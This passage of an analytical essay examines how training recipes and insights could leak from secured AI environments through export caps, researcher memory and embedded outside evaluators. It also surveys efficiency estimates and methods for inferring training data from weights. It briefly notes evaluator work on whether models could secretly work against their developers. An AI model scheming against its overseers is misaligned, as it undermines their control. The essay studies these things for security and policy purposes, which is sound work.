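The exact value of the cap matters most for adapters, transcripts and code. A cap of 100 MB a week lets an adapter out in a few days. At 1 MB a week, the same adapter takes eight months and uses up the honest researchers' entire export allowance, so somebody would probably notice. A larger collection of transcripts becomes as hard to steal as weights. Text compresses well, so the times for code and transcripts could be several times shorter than those in the table, but the pattern is the same. An operator who worries about distillation therefore has a good reason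 to choose a low cap, even though it does not stop recipes from leaking.

### Capping harder

Lowering the cap to 10 KB a week would make research close to impossible and still not stop recipes from leaking. Everybody in the environment would have to share about three pages of text, with no charts. A 30 KB recipe would take three weeks to export, and a one-paragraph finding would get out on the first day. Any cap that lets a researcher export a written explanation of a result also lets them export an equally long explanation of why the model works.

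An operator could release only one bit, a verdict of pass or fail. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (Américo, Alvim and McIver, 2018) uses a password checker to show that some leakage is unavoidable, because the checker has to reveal whether the password was right. A test of whether a model exceeds a fixed danger threshold could work the same way, and one bit may be enough for it. Most research could not continue under this limit, because a verdict does not show why a model failed, whether the test was faulty, or what to try next, and outsiders cannot check a result if the evidence has to stay inside.

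Even one bit can help a competitor. In the search among eight designs, the first bit was the most valuable. News that a model can do a certain task is also a verdict of "pass". Verdicts add up, so three can identify one design out of eight, and thirty can distinguish more than a billion possibilities. Kawamoto and colleagues study this accumulation in an anonymity protocol that users have to repeat when their connections change, with each repetition leaking more about them. An operator who releases one verdict per experiment has to count the total released across all experiments.

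Moskowitz and Kang saw the same trade-off in their own field and warned against ending up with a "secure brick". They calculated how far security measures slow down one kind of database, which keeps copies at several levels of secrecy and accepts an update only if all the users involved agree. Whether an update is accepted or refused can leak information from the secret levels. Refusing some updates at random can obscure the leak, but ordinary users then have to keep trying. If 15 users each refuse 10 percent of the time, an update takes about 5 attempts on average. At 20 percent it takes 28, and at 35 percent about 640.

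They found a better compromise for a different setting, in which a program sends messages to a more secret system and needs only to know that they arrived. Their device, the "pump", stores each message and confirms receipt after a partly random delay, which makes even a short covert message slow to send, with little loss of performance. It works because the confirmations carry no content that anyone needs. Research exports, however, exist to carry content. Random delays would leave that content intact, and random errors would spoil it for the honest reader too. Requiring exports to follow fixed forms is more promising, because it limits what the bits can express as well as how many there are.

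Training recipes and algorithmic insights can leak under any cap that lets researchers take out a written finding. The exception is an environment that releases only a few verdicts, and very little research can happen there.

### Memory

The bound covers a leak only if the count of k bits includes everything that reaches the recipient. Américo and colleagues define a system's output as anything an adversary can observe about its behaviour, including how long it runs and how much power it uses. By that definition, whatever appears on a researcher's screen inside the environment is an output. The export cap does not count it because the data stays inside the environment, but the researcher who saw it leaves at the end of the day.

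Someone who reads 250 words a minute for six hours takes in about 90,000 words, or roughly 540 KB of text. People forget nearly all of it and can't recite a table of weights. But a researcher needs to remember only a paragraph to pass on the main idea of a technique, and only a number from one to eight to pass on the result of a search among eight designs.

Even if an operator allowed no data exports, researchers could still leak what they see. To prevent this with a limit on bits, the operator would have to apply the limit to what researchers see, but a researcher who can see only a few bits about a model cannot study it.

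## How much a small insight can be worth

The third premise of the argument about small leaks is that some insights of only a few kilobytes greatly increase an AI system's capability. In the example of the eight designs, three bits saved an outsider $35 million, but only because each trial cost $10 million. To test the premise, we need to know how much real insights are worth. Researchers mostly measure this in computing power, which is easy to convert into money.

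### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). If a new recipe needs two-thirds of the FLOP to train an equally capable model, it is 1.5 times as efficient. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this efficiency gain. A run of 100 units with the new recipe has an effective compute of 150 units, the amount the old recipe would need to produce an equally good model.

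Suppose the run cost $200 million with the old recipe, about what RAND cites for Gemini Ultra:

```
saving = cost × (1 − 1/gain)
       = $200 million × (1 − 1/1.5)
       ≈ $67 million
```

The developer could instead spend the full $200 million and get a better model that would have cost $300 million with the old recipe. By that measure, the insight is worth $100 million. Both figures assume that a run's cost rises in proportion to its compute.

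Neither figure includes the cost of finding the insight, which a thief also avoids. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model used $5.6 million of computing power. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, that sum leaves out the earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, and analysts estimate that the company has spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. The hardware did many other jobs, so the difference isn't the price of the recipe, but a recipe can easily cost more to find than to use once.

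### A $100 million secret

At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to a TechCrunch report reposted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. He thought that spies, probably Chinese, were trying to steal these secrets and might be succeeding.

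Amodei is in a position to know, but he also had a reason to make the secrets sound valuable. He was asking the American government to help protect AI companies, and Anthropic had made a similar request to the White House earlier that month. The report gives no example of such a secret and does not specify whether $100 million was the cost of finding one, the saving from using it, or something else.

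If he meant the saving, the claim's plausibility depends on the size of the training run. A secret has to double training efficiency to save $100 million on a $200 million run, but a gain of about 11 percent is enough on a $1 billion run. A developer with a very large budget could therefore have several modest improvements that each save $100 million, although the same lines of code would save a small company very little.

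### Estimates of progress as a whole

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known measurement of how fast training recipes improve. The researchers collected test results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, measuring how well each model predicted the words of Wikipedia articles or of another standard collection of English text. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size and the amount of text it trained on, and let training efficiency improve from year to year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

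At that rate, a run that costs $200 million today would cost $100 million in eight months. A secret that saved $100 million on that run would equal eight months of the whole field's progress, so there could not be many of them. On a $1 billion run, a secret that saved the same amount would equal only about five weeks of progress, and the field could produce ten in a year.

Ho and colleagues extrapolated their trend and calculated that better recipes did as much for language models between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Developers also increased compute about a million-fold in those years. But no two models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. Their method covers only the main training run, and it cannot separate better algorithms from better text or measure the gain from a particular technique.

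Later estimates are mostly higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using their results on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). They used three families of Llama models, each with several sizes, to estimate how much capability extra compute adds when the recipe stays the same, and credited the rest of the improvement to better algorithms and data. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls 6-fold each year. One Llama family gave a figure of about 4 and another about 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

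In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, Scher (2025) estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a level of capability falls after some developer first reaches it. Scher did this work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. For each level, Scher drew a trend line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median trend is a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average gives nearly 60-fold.

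The individual trends vary from 2-fold at one level to 30,000-fold at the level just below it. A commenter argued that this much variation shows the method is unreliable, and blamed two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute. Scher repeated the analysis without them and got 16-fold and 44-fold, which addresses the objection about the two models better than the one about the method's reliability. Scher expects a figure of 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

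| Estimate | Period and stage | Yearly fall in compute needed | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023, main training run only | About 3-fold | About 2 to 6 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly main training run | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | 2023–2025, catching up | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training compute | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The last row comes from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of these estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The review calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still considers progress of several-fold a year likely, because different methods agree on it. Even the lowest central estimate is large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about 5-fold a year. Combined with a 3-fold yearly gain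 in efficiency, that means effective compute grows about 15-fold a year.

These figures show that knowledge as a whole is very valuable, but the argument about small leaks depends on a single insight being both small and valuable. Epoch AI explains why the totals are a poor guide to the value of a single insight. GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved 10-fold a year, V3's recipe should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Yet the two designs do not look different enough to account for that gain.

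### Three compact techniques

Individual techniques provide a more direct test. One of the shortest is a rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. A run uses roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. With the budget fixed, doubling the model halves the text. The scaling law describes how the error depends on both:

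```
error = E + A / N^a + B / D^b
```

E is the error that no model can avoid. The second term is the penalty for having too few weights and the third is the penalty for having too little text. A, B, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with more compute to put most of it into larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the number of weights and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's team had reached the wrong conclusion partly because its experiments were small.

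A made-up example shows how much compute a poor balance can waste. Suppose A and B are both 1, both exponents are 1/3, and the units are such that a balanced run has N = D = 1. The avoidable error is then 1 + 1 = 2. If a developer uses the same compute to train a model eight times as large on an eighth of the text, the avoidable error is 1/2 + 2 = 2.5. A balanced run can reach 2.5 with N and D both at 0.512, which takes 0.512 × 0.512, or 26 percent, of the compute. Following the rule therefore makes training 3.8 times as efficient in this case.

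The estimates for real models are similar. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that the new rule cut the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4 for the largest models of the time. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the gain at a factor of 3.7 for 2023 models, assuming developers had been following the older rule. The new rule, "Scale data and weights equally", is 30 characters long, and a developer also needs one number, the starting ratio of data to weights. A 2- to 4-fold gain would save $100 million to $150 million on a $200 million run.

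The rule has since become less important because it minimises only the cost of training. A developer with many customers also cares about the cost of running the model, which is lower for a small model. According to Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, developers now train their models up to 100 times as much as the rule recommends for their size.

Adam, an optimiser whose eight lines of pseudocode take up fewer than 200 bytes, is worth less. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, training small transformers with and without each of several techniques and comparing the compute needed to reach the same error. Replacing Adam with stochastic gradient descent, an older and simpler method that moves each weight by the gradient times the learning rate, increased the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. The gap did not seem to widen as the models grew.

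Even this may overstate Adam's value. The researchers found stochastic gradient descent so hard to tune that they could barely make it work when the model processed more than 128 examples at a time, but they cite a 2025 study by Srećković and colleagues that almost closed the gap with Adam by using better settings. Part of Adam's value is that developers don't have to search for those settings, so a thief who stole them might do nearly as well with stochastic gradient descent.

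Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is the most recent of the three and seems to be the most valuable. The model writes several attempts at each problem, a program grades them, and further training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. After many rounds, the model writes longer reasoning before it answers and solves harder problems.

In a 2025 estimate that Epoch AI includes in its review, Ho and Berg compared early reasoning models with conventional ones on difficult science and mathematics questions. They estimated that the switch to reasoning was worth roughly a 10-fold increase in the compute of the main training run. If a conventional model cost $200 million to train, one that matched the reasoning model on those tests would have cost about $2 billion. But reasoning models cost much more to run because they write much more text, and the estimate covers only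 tests on which working through a problem helps. It also compares finished models from different developers and dates, which is weaker evidence than an ablation.

| Technique | Length of the idea | Estimated gain | Saving on a $200 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing text and weights equally | 30 characters and a ratio | 2 to 4 | $100–150 million |
| Adam instead of stochastic gradient descent | Under 200 bytes | Under 2 | Under $100 million |
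| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 44 characters, or tens of kilobytes for a full recipe | About 10 on some tests | Up to $180 million, less the extra cost of running the model |

Other post-training techniques besides reasoning training also have large estimated gains. Epoch AI lists a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, whose rough calculations put the gain from most individual techniques between 5 and 30. All three techniques in the table are public, and researchers have had years to measure the first two. Nobody outside the companies can measure the secrets that Amodei had in mind, so the table shows that small, valuable insights exist but not how many are still secret.

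### A few large gains and many small ones

Stealing a single insight can be valuable because a few techniques seem to account for most of the gains in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues combined the gains from the main techniques between 2012 and 2023, starting from the LSTM, the standard type of language model before the transformer. They estimate that models became about 3,360 times as efficient. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, the new balance between the amount of training text and the number of weights a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted a factor of 2.6. Because the gains multiply, they are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where the first two account for 88 percent of the total.

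That is good evidence that one compact idea can be worth more than dozens of others together. Developers today have less reason for alarm, since every competitor already has both ideas. Most of the other changes the researchers tested improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5, and an average secret is more likely to resemble those than the transformer. A 1.5-fold gain would still save about $67 million on a $200 million run.

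The gains also overlap. If the separate gains measured in the ablations multiplied, the modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Suppose two tricks each multiply efficiency by 1.5 alone but only by 1.8 together. For a recipient who already uses the first, the second multiplies efficiency by only 1.8 ÷ 1.5 = 1.2, which saves $33 million instead of $67 million. A leaked insight is therefore worth most to someone whose own recipe lacks anything like it, and its value to the recipient can differ from its value to the developer it leaked from.

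Some researchers think most of the gains came from better data rather than better algorithms. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, contrasts Llama 2, which learned mostly from ordinary web pages, with Qwen3, which trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions designed to improve its test results. Patel and Han tried to measure the two effects separately. They took a typical public model recipe and a typical public text collection for different years from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Between 2019 and 2025, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

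Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same public copy of the web. The improvement was in the method of selection, such as training a small program to predict which pages will help a model learn. A description of the method might take up only a few kilobytes, so a small leak could reveal it even though the text itself takes up gigabytes. But no short note can replace text that a developer has bought from experts or generated with its own models. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, so developers evidently find the text itself worth paying for.

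Patel and Han also doubt that efficiency is the right way to value model recipes. They think many improvements mattered mainly because they made larger runs possible, since training at scale can become unstable or run out of memory. Such an insight might show no gain in a small test, yet save a developer from losing an entire run.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The transformer's factor of 352 is an extrapolation to the computing budgets of 2023. In the experiments, its advantage over the LSTM was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's reading of the results. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77-fold at the budgets of 2017. They call such a gain scale-dependent, unlike gains such as Adam's, which stay about the same at every size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical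 technique that gives a 2-fold gain at 10^15 FLOP and a 1,000-fold gain at 10^25.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a simple model of the extreme case. Usually, economists assume that capability is the quality of the algorithms, A, multiplied by the training compute, T. The alternative is

```
capability = min(A, T) × T
```

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. A developer with T = 10 whose algorithms improve from A = 5 to A = 20 goes from a capability of 50 to 100. A developer with T = 5 stays at 25, however good the algorithms become. Under the usual formula, the same improvement would have quadrupled the capability of both.

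If real progress is anything like this, a small insight could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a recipient with a great deal of compute and nothing to one without it. Either recipient would also find the insight hard to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent technique may look unimpressive in a small test, so a thief who stole several ideas might discard the best one. A short note saying which idea worked at full scale would then be worth more than a description of the idea.

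The evidence for scale dependence is still limited. Gundlach and colleagues' transformers had at most 29 million weights, and their experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP. They extrapolated to budgets thousands of times larger, so small changes in the measured trend would greatly change the result. Even their total of 3,360 falls short of the 22,000 that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, though better text or untested techniques might account for the difference. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that the bias towards large scale may have arisen because developers were rapidly increasing their compute, which gave them good reason to look for techniques that worked well at large scale. With less compute, they might have found more techniques that work at any size.

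### Insights compared with weights

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, without doing any research, but an insight such as reinforcement learning from human feedback improves every model the thief trains later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think this makes certain insights worth more, in some respects, than any single model.

Suppose a thief can steal either the weights of a model that cost $200 million to train or an insight that makes training 1.5 times as efficient. The weights save him $200 million once, if he would otherwise have trained such a model himself. The insight saves him $67 million on every run of that size, so after three runs it has saved him as much as the weights. If his budget instead doubles with each run, from $200 million to $400 million and then $800 million, the insight saves him $67 million, $133 million and $267 million, or $467 million in all.

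The insight is worth more than the weights only if it lasts. A better technique might replace it after one run, or make part of its gain redundant, as happened with some of the tricks in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Weights also lose value when better models appear, but a thief who uses them at once will have benefited by then. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can also reveal some of the innovations that went into them, and a thief can use the stolen model as a teacher for his next one.

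Stealing an insight differs most from stealing weights when the recipient has little compute. An insight that multiplies the value of training by 1.5 is worth nothing to someone who can't afford any training, whereas stolen weights would give him a frontier model for the cost of running it.

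## What someone working beside the weights can learn

The fourth premise of the argument about small leaks is that someone who works beside the weights can learn some of the small and valuable insights. This is easy to accept for a developer's own researchers, some of whom wrote the training recipe, but they learned it at their desks and in meetings and would know it even if they had never entered a weight-holding environment. The premise is harder to establish for outside evaluators and academic researchers, who arrive without that knowledge. How much they can learn depends on what the developer lets them see.

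### Four levels of access

| Access | What the person sees | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The model's answers to prompts | What the model can do and where it fails |
| Internal activations | The numbers the model calculates on the way to an answer | The number of layers, their width, and something of how the model represents ideas |
| Full weights and model code | Every learned number and the program that uses them | The whole architecture, and faint traces of the training data |
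| Training documents and staff | Logs, datasets, training code and the people who made the choices | The rest of the recipe, and what failed |

**Queries.** Anyone with an account can query a released model. An evaluator may also be able to query a model that nobody else outside the company has seen, which makes their observations of its behaviour more valuable. Queries occasionally reveal more than behaviour. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered part of a commercial model's weights through queries alone (*Stealing part of a production language model*).

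A language model is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. Researchers who study how models work look for patterns in these lists that correspond to an idea or an intention to deceive. The number of lists gives the number of layers, and the length of a list gives the model's width, though other details of the architecture are more interesting.

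**Weights and code.** Someone who can open the weight files can read most of the architecture from the shapes of the tables. Suppose a model's files contain these:

```
embedding             100,000 × 4,096
layer 1, query          4,096 × 4,096
layer 1, key            4,096 × 1,024
layer 1, expansion      4,096 × 16,384
...and similar tables up to layer 60
```

The model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a width of 4,096 and 60 layers. Each layer widens its list of numbers fourfold before narrowing it again. The key table is a quarter of the size of the query table, which is typical of a design that saves memory when the model runs. The shapes do not show how each layer divides its query numbers among its "heads", which look up different information in the text. The 4,096 numbers could be split into 32 heads of 128 or 64 heads of 64. The number of heads is in the code that runs the model,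 along with the method for keeping track of word order. All of this fits into a few kilobytes, as it does in OpenAI's configuration file for gpt-oss-120b.

Most of the newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues tested brought only small gains, so a typical architecture may contain no major secret. But unlike a stolen list of ideas, it shows which ideas the developer trusted enough to use in a very expensive run.

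Someone working beside the weights mostly cannot learn the optimiser's schedule, the failed experiments or the data pipeline. The finished weights are the total of an enormous number of small adjustments made in training, and different sequences of adjustments can produce the same total. Failed experiments produced other weights, which the developer has no reason to store with the successful ones. The data pipeline affects the weights only through the text it lets in, and its filtering programs are kept elsewhere.

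Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. A series of checkpoints shows how far the weights moved in each stage. A checkpoint saved for restarting an interrupted run usually also includes the optimiser's running averages, which show what kind of optimiser the developer used.

**Documents and staff.** Someone with access to a developer's documents and staff can read the training recipe and ask the people who developed it to explain it, instead of inferring it. A developer can give an evaluator this access without access to the weights.

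### Working back from the weights to the data

Several research groups have tried to recover parts of the training recipe that the weights do not show directly. If their methods worked at full scale, someone with only the weights could work out a data mixture that the developer had kept out of the environment.

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the mixture of text used in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples. The method assumes that the analyst has the weights from before and after fine-tuning and can take samples of each kind of text that might have been used. The difference between the two sets of weights shows the direction in which fine-tuning moved them. Kinds of text whose samples would push the weights in a similar direction probably made up more of the mixture. A small neural network, trained on cases where the mixture is known,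 converts these measurements into a percentage for each kind of text.

They tested the method on BERT and the smallest GPT-2, two older language models with roughly 100 million weights each. The kinds of text were categories in four public datasets, such as news topics. For each dataset, they fine-tuned each model on 40 different mixtures of 5,000 examples. They compared WARP with a guess that every category had an equal share, and with membership inference, an older approach that judges whether the model trained on each sample and then counts the results. The table shows the average error in the estimated share of a category, in percentage points.

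| Dataset | Categories | Equal shares | BERT, membership inference | BERT, WARP | GPT-2, membership inference | GPT-2, WARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (logical relations between sentences) | 3 | 22.0 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 21.4 | 10.6 |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 17.9 | 8.4 | 3.4 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Yelp (opinions in reviews) | 5 | 14.9 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 9.1 | 12.9 |
| Yahoo (question topics) | 10 | 6.9 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
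| Average | | 15.4 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 14.1 | 10.4 |

WARP's average error is about a quarter lower than that of membership inference for both models. The paper's table gives reductions of 27 and 26 percent, although its text gives 35 and 30. Membership inference did better in four of the eight comparisons, including both with ten categories, and real data mixtures often have at least that many. For GPT-2 on the Yahoo data, WARP was barely more accurate than assuming equal shares. An average error of 10 percentage points would leave a competitor unsure whether a mixture contained 20 percent code or 40 percent.

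Real checkpoints from the middle of training did not help. The method performed better with artificial ones, which Huang and colleagues made by blending the two sets of weights. They suggest that real training paths are too noisy. Their results cover a single round of fine-tuning, not the main training run. Frontier models go through several stages of training with different goals, and Huang and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the method still works in that case.

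Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, look for substitute data rather than proportions. They also assume that the analyst has the weights from before and after fine-tuning and knows which optimiser the developer used and for how many steps. Their method searches public text for documents that would together move the first set of weights towards the second, and the fine-tuned model labels them.

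The main test used a GPT-2 model with 355 million weights, fine-tuned on 10,000 examples to sort news by topic. The method then picked 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000 taken from Wikipedia. A new model trained on those passages sorted 80 percent of the news correctly, compared with 66 percent for random passages and 88 percent for the real data. The method did less well on two other tasks, scoring 60 percent against 88 for the real data when sorting text into 14 categories, and 64 against 81 on film reviews.

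They also tested Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, measuring perplexity, where lower means better text prediction. For the larger model, the selected documents gave a perplexity of 2.3, against 3.3 for random documents and 2.0 for the real data. For the smaller model, the selected documents gave 2.61, barely better than the 2.63 from simply choosing the most predictable documents. Wrong guesses about the optimiser made only a small difference.

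In the Llama tests, the selected documents were no more similar to the real training data than random documents. The method therefore finds substitutes that have a similar effect in training, which might be all a competitor wants. If the substitutes are public web pages, a list of a thousand of their addresses takes about 60 KB.

Work on hyperparameters is older and even further from practice. In *Hyper-Representations*, Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021) studied large collections of tiny image-recognition networks that differed in their training settings. They trained another network to summarise each tiny network's weights, then tried to predict the settings from the summaries. In the four collections with the largest networks, of 4,970 weights each, they identified the activation function (a simple formula applied inside each layer) 87 to 90 percent of the time. The summaries explained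 only 37 to 49 percent of the variance in learning rate, a setting that would be more useful to a thief because the code already shows the activation function.

Even these results overstate how well the method works. In those four collections, every network started from the same random seed, and Schürholt and colleagues found that settings were harder to predict when the seeds varied. The method also needs many similar networks with known settings to learn from. Nobody has such a collection for frontier models, and a model with a trillion weights is about 200 million times as large as the networks in the study.

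None of the three studies tested a frontier model, and the largest model in any of them had 3 billion weights. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 gives some idea of how hard it is to identify training data from the weights of a full-size model. Anyone can download both R1 and the model it started from, yet Morris and colleagues mention public speculation in 2025 about what data had turned one into the other. This suggests that the data could not easily be read from the weights.

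On present evidence, an outsider can learn the architecture from the weights and code, but little else about the recipe. They could still learn a good deal by observing how the model behaves.

### Behavioural observations

Someone with only the lowest level of access can observe the model's behaviour, and an observation can be shorter than any training recipe. The observations that matter here are that the model has a particular ability, how to bring it out, and where the model fails.

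Someone working beside the weights can learn that an unreleased model has a particular ability. Suppose a developer is considering a new kind of training that costs $50 million to try and is worth $150 million if it works. It thinks the chance of success is 20 percent, so it expects to lose $20 million and does not start. Then it learns that a rival's unreleased model already has the ability this training is meant to produce, and raises its estimate to 80 percent. It now expects to gain $70 million, so it has reason to start, even though it has learned nothing about the rival's method.

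Reasoning models are an example of an idea that outsiders can see. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, users could tell that the model worked through a problem at length before answering and that this made it better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI hid the full reasoning and showed a summary, but it said publicly that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning. Competitors could then learn without spying that the approach worked, but they still did not know which problems OpenAI had used, how it had graded the attempts or what had gone wrong along the way.

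When a model is about to go on sale, an evaluator's observation about it does not stay secret for long. The observation is most valuable in the months between the first successful test inside the company and the release. Outside evaluators are now most likely to be present during those months, because developers want them to examine models before and during internal use. Some models are never released to the public, and observations about them may stay secret for much longer.

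**How to draw out a model's abilities.** Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities have to try hard to find them, varying the prompts, tools and time, because a weak attempt could make a dangerous model look safe. They may end up knowing how to get the best out of a model as well as its developer does. A prompt that exploits a quirk of one model is useless to a company that doesn't have that model, but anyone can use a prompt that works on many models, as "let's think step by step" once did.

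A list of a model's failures is mostly useful to people who want to misuse the model, because it shows them which safeguards are weak. A competitor can also use it to see which problems a rival's training has not solved and perhaps which approaches to avoid. But many evaluations are meant to tell the public about failures, and a developer that kept all failures secret would have little reason to invite evaluators in.

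There is less evidence on behavioural observations than on weights. Nobody seems to have measured how much time or money a competitor saves by learning of one, and the figures in the example are invented. The premise only requires that someone working beside the weights can learn such things, and evaluators have to learn them to do their job.

### How much an outside evaluator sees

An evaluator with a narrow task and a few weeks to do it learns far less than an employee who has spent years at a company, hears about projects over lunch, remembers the runs that failed and knows which colleague to ask. Until recently, this was a strong objection to comparing the two. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, Anthropic gave it some existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

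Evaluators have been asking for much more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a January proposal with more than forty authors, some of them at METR and Apollo Research, calls for auditors to have deep access to non-public information, including model internals, training processes, records of how a company divides up its computing power, and interviews with staff. Auditors would see more when the audit is meant to give more confidence. The proposal defines four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the first. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but they would need to know nearly as much about the model as the people who built it. Brundage and colleagues do not think the top two levels are feasible yet.

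In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match him. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR was getting "employee-like access". The company wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. It says some relevant information, including commercially sensitive details of computing and training, has to stay out of public reports, so it wants evaluators to see that information instead.

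Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the other tiers have less access, and those in the lowest tier need approval to publish.

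Accounts differ on whether METR can see the architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, lists it among the things that "remain off limits". CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists certain architecture details among the things Anthropic can remove from METR's publications, so METR may see them. Either way, Anthropic evidently thinks the architecture is worth protecting. If NDTV's account is right, METR has access to much of the information in the fourth row of the table of access levels but not to the main secret in the third.

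OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four assessors. As quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company offers them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and technical documentation, depending on the task. The terms below come mainly from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the announcements reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

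| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Could models secretly work against their developers? | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to training, some researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, the model's recorded attempts at training and test tasks, monitoring records |
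| Transluce, six weeks | How good are OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour after training? | Those tests, on site |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Model internals |

Critics think the assessors' access falls well short of the employee-level access Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow tasks, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues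 that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

These restrictions weaken premise 4 less than one might expect, because they mostly limit conversation. Employees learn about failed projects and other teams' ideas through casual talk, so the assessors will miss a great deal of unwritten knowledge. But the written material they receive is close to the most valuable part of a recipe. METR's task at OpenAI concerns a reinforcement learning run, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems had the largest estimated gain of the three compact techniques in the previous section. Someone who reads the model's recorded attempts can see what kinds of problems it trained on, which is much of what outsiders could not learn from o1.

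METR's first report from inside Anthropic gives the most direct evidence that evaluators learn things of value to competitors. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked there for more than eleven weeks, with a total effort of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep out confidential details that might help other developers move faster.

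So Anthropic concluded that a small team of visitors from METR had, in less than three months, learned information that could speed up its rivals. Anthropic made this judgement itself and had a commercial reason to redact generously. METR was studying how fast Anthropic improves its models, so much of the evidence may concern computing budgets or productivity rather than training recipes. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, even for Anthropic's own researchers. But the redactions only kept the information from the report's readers, and the visitors still know it.

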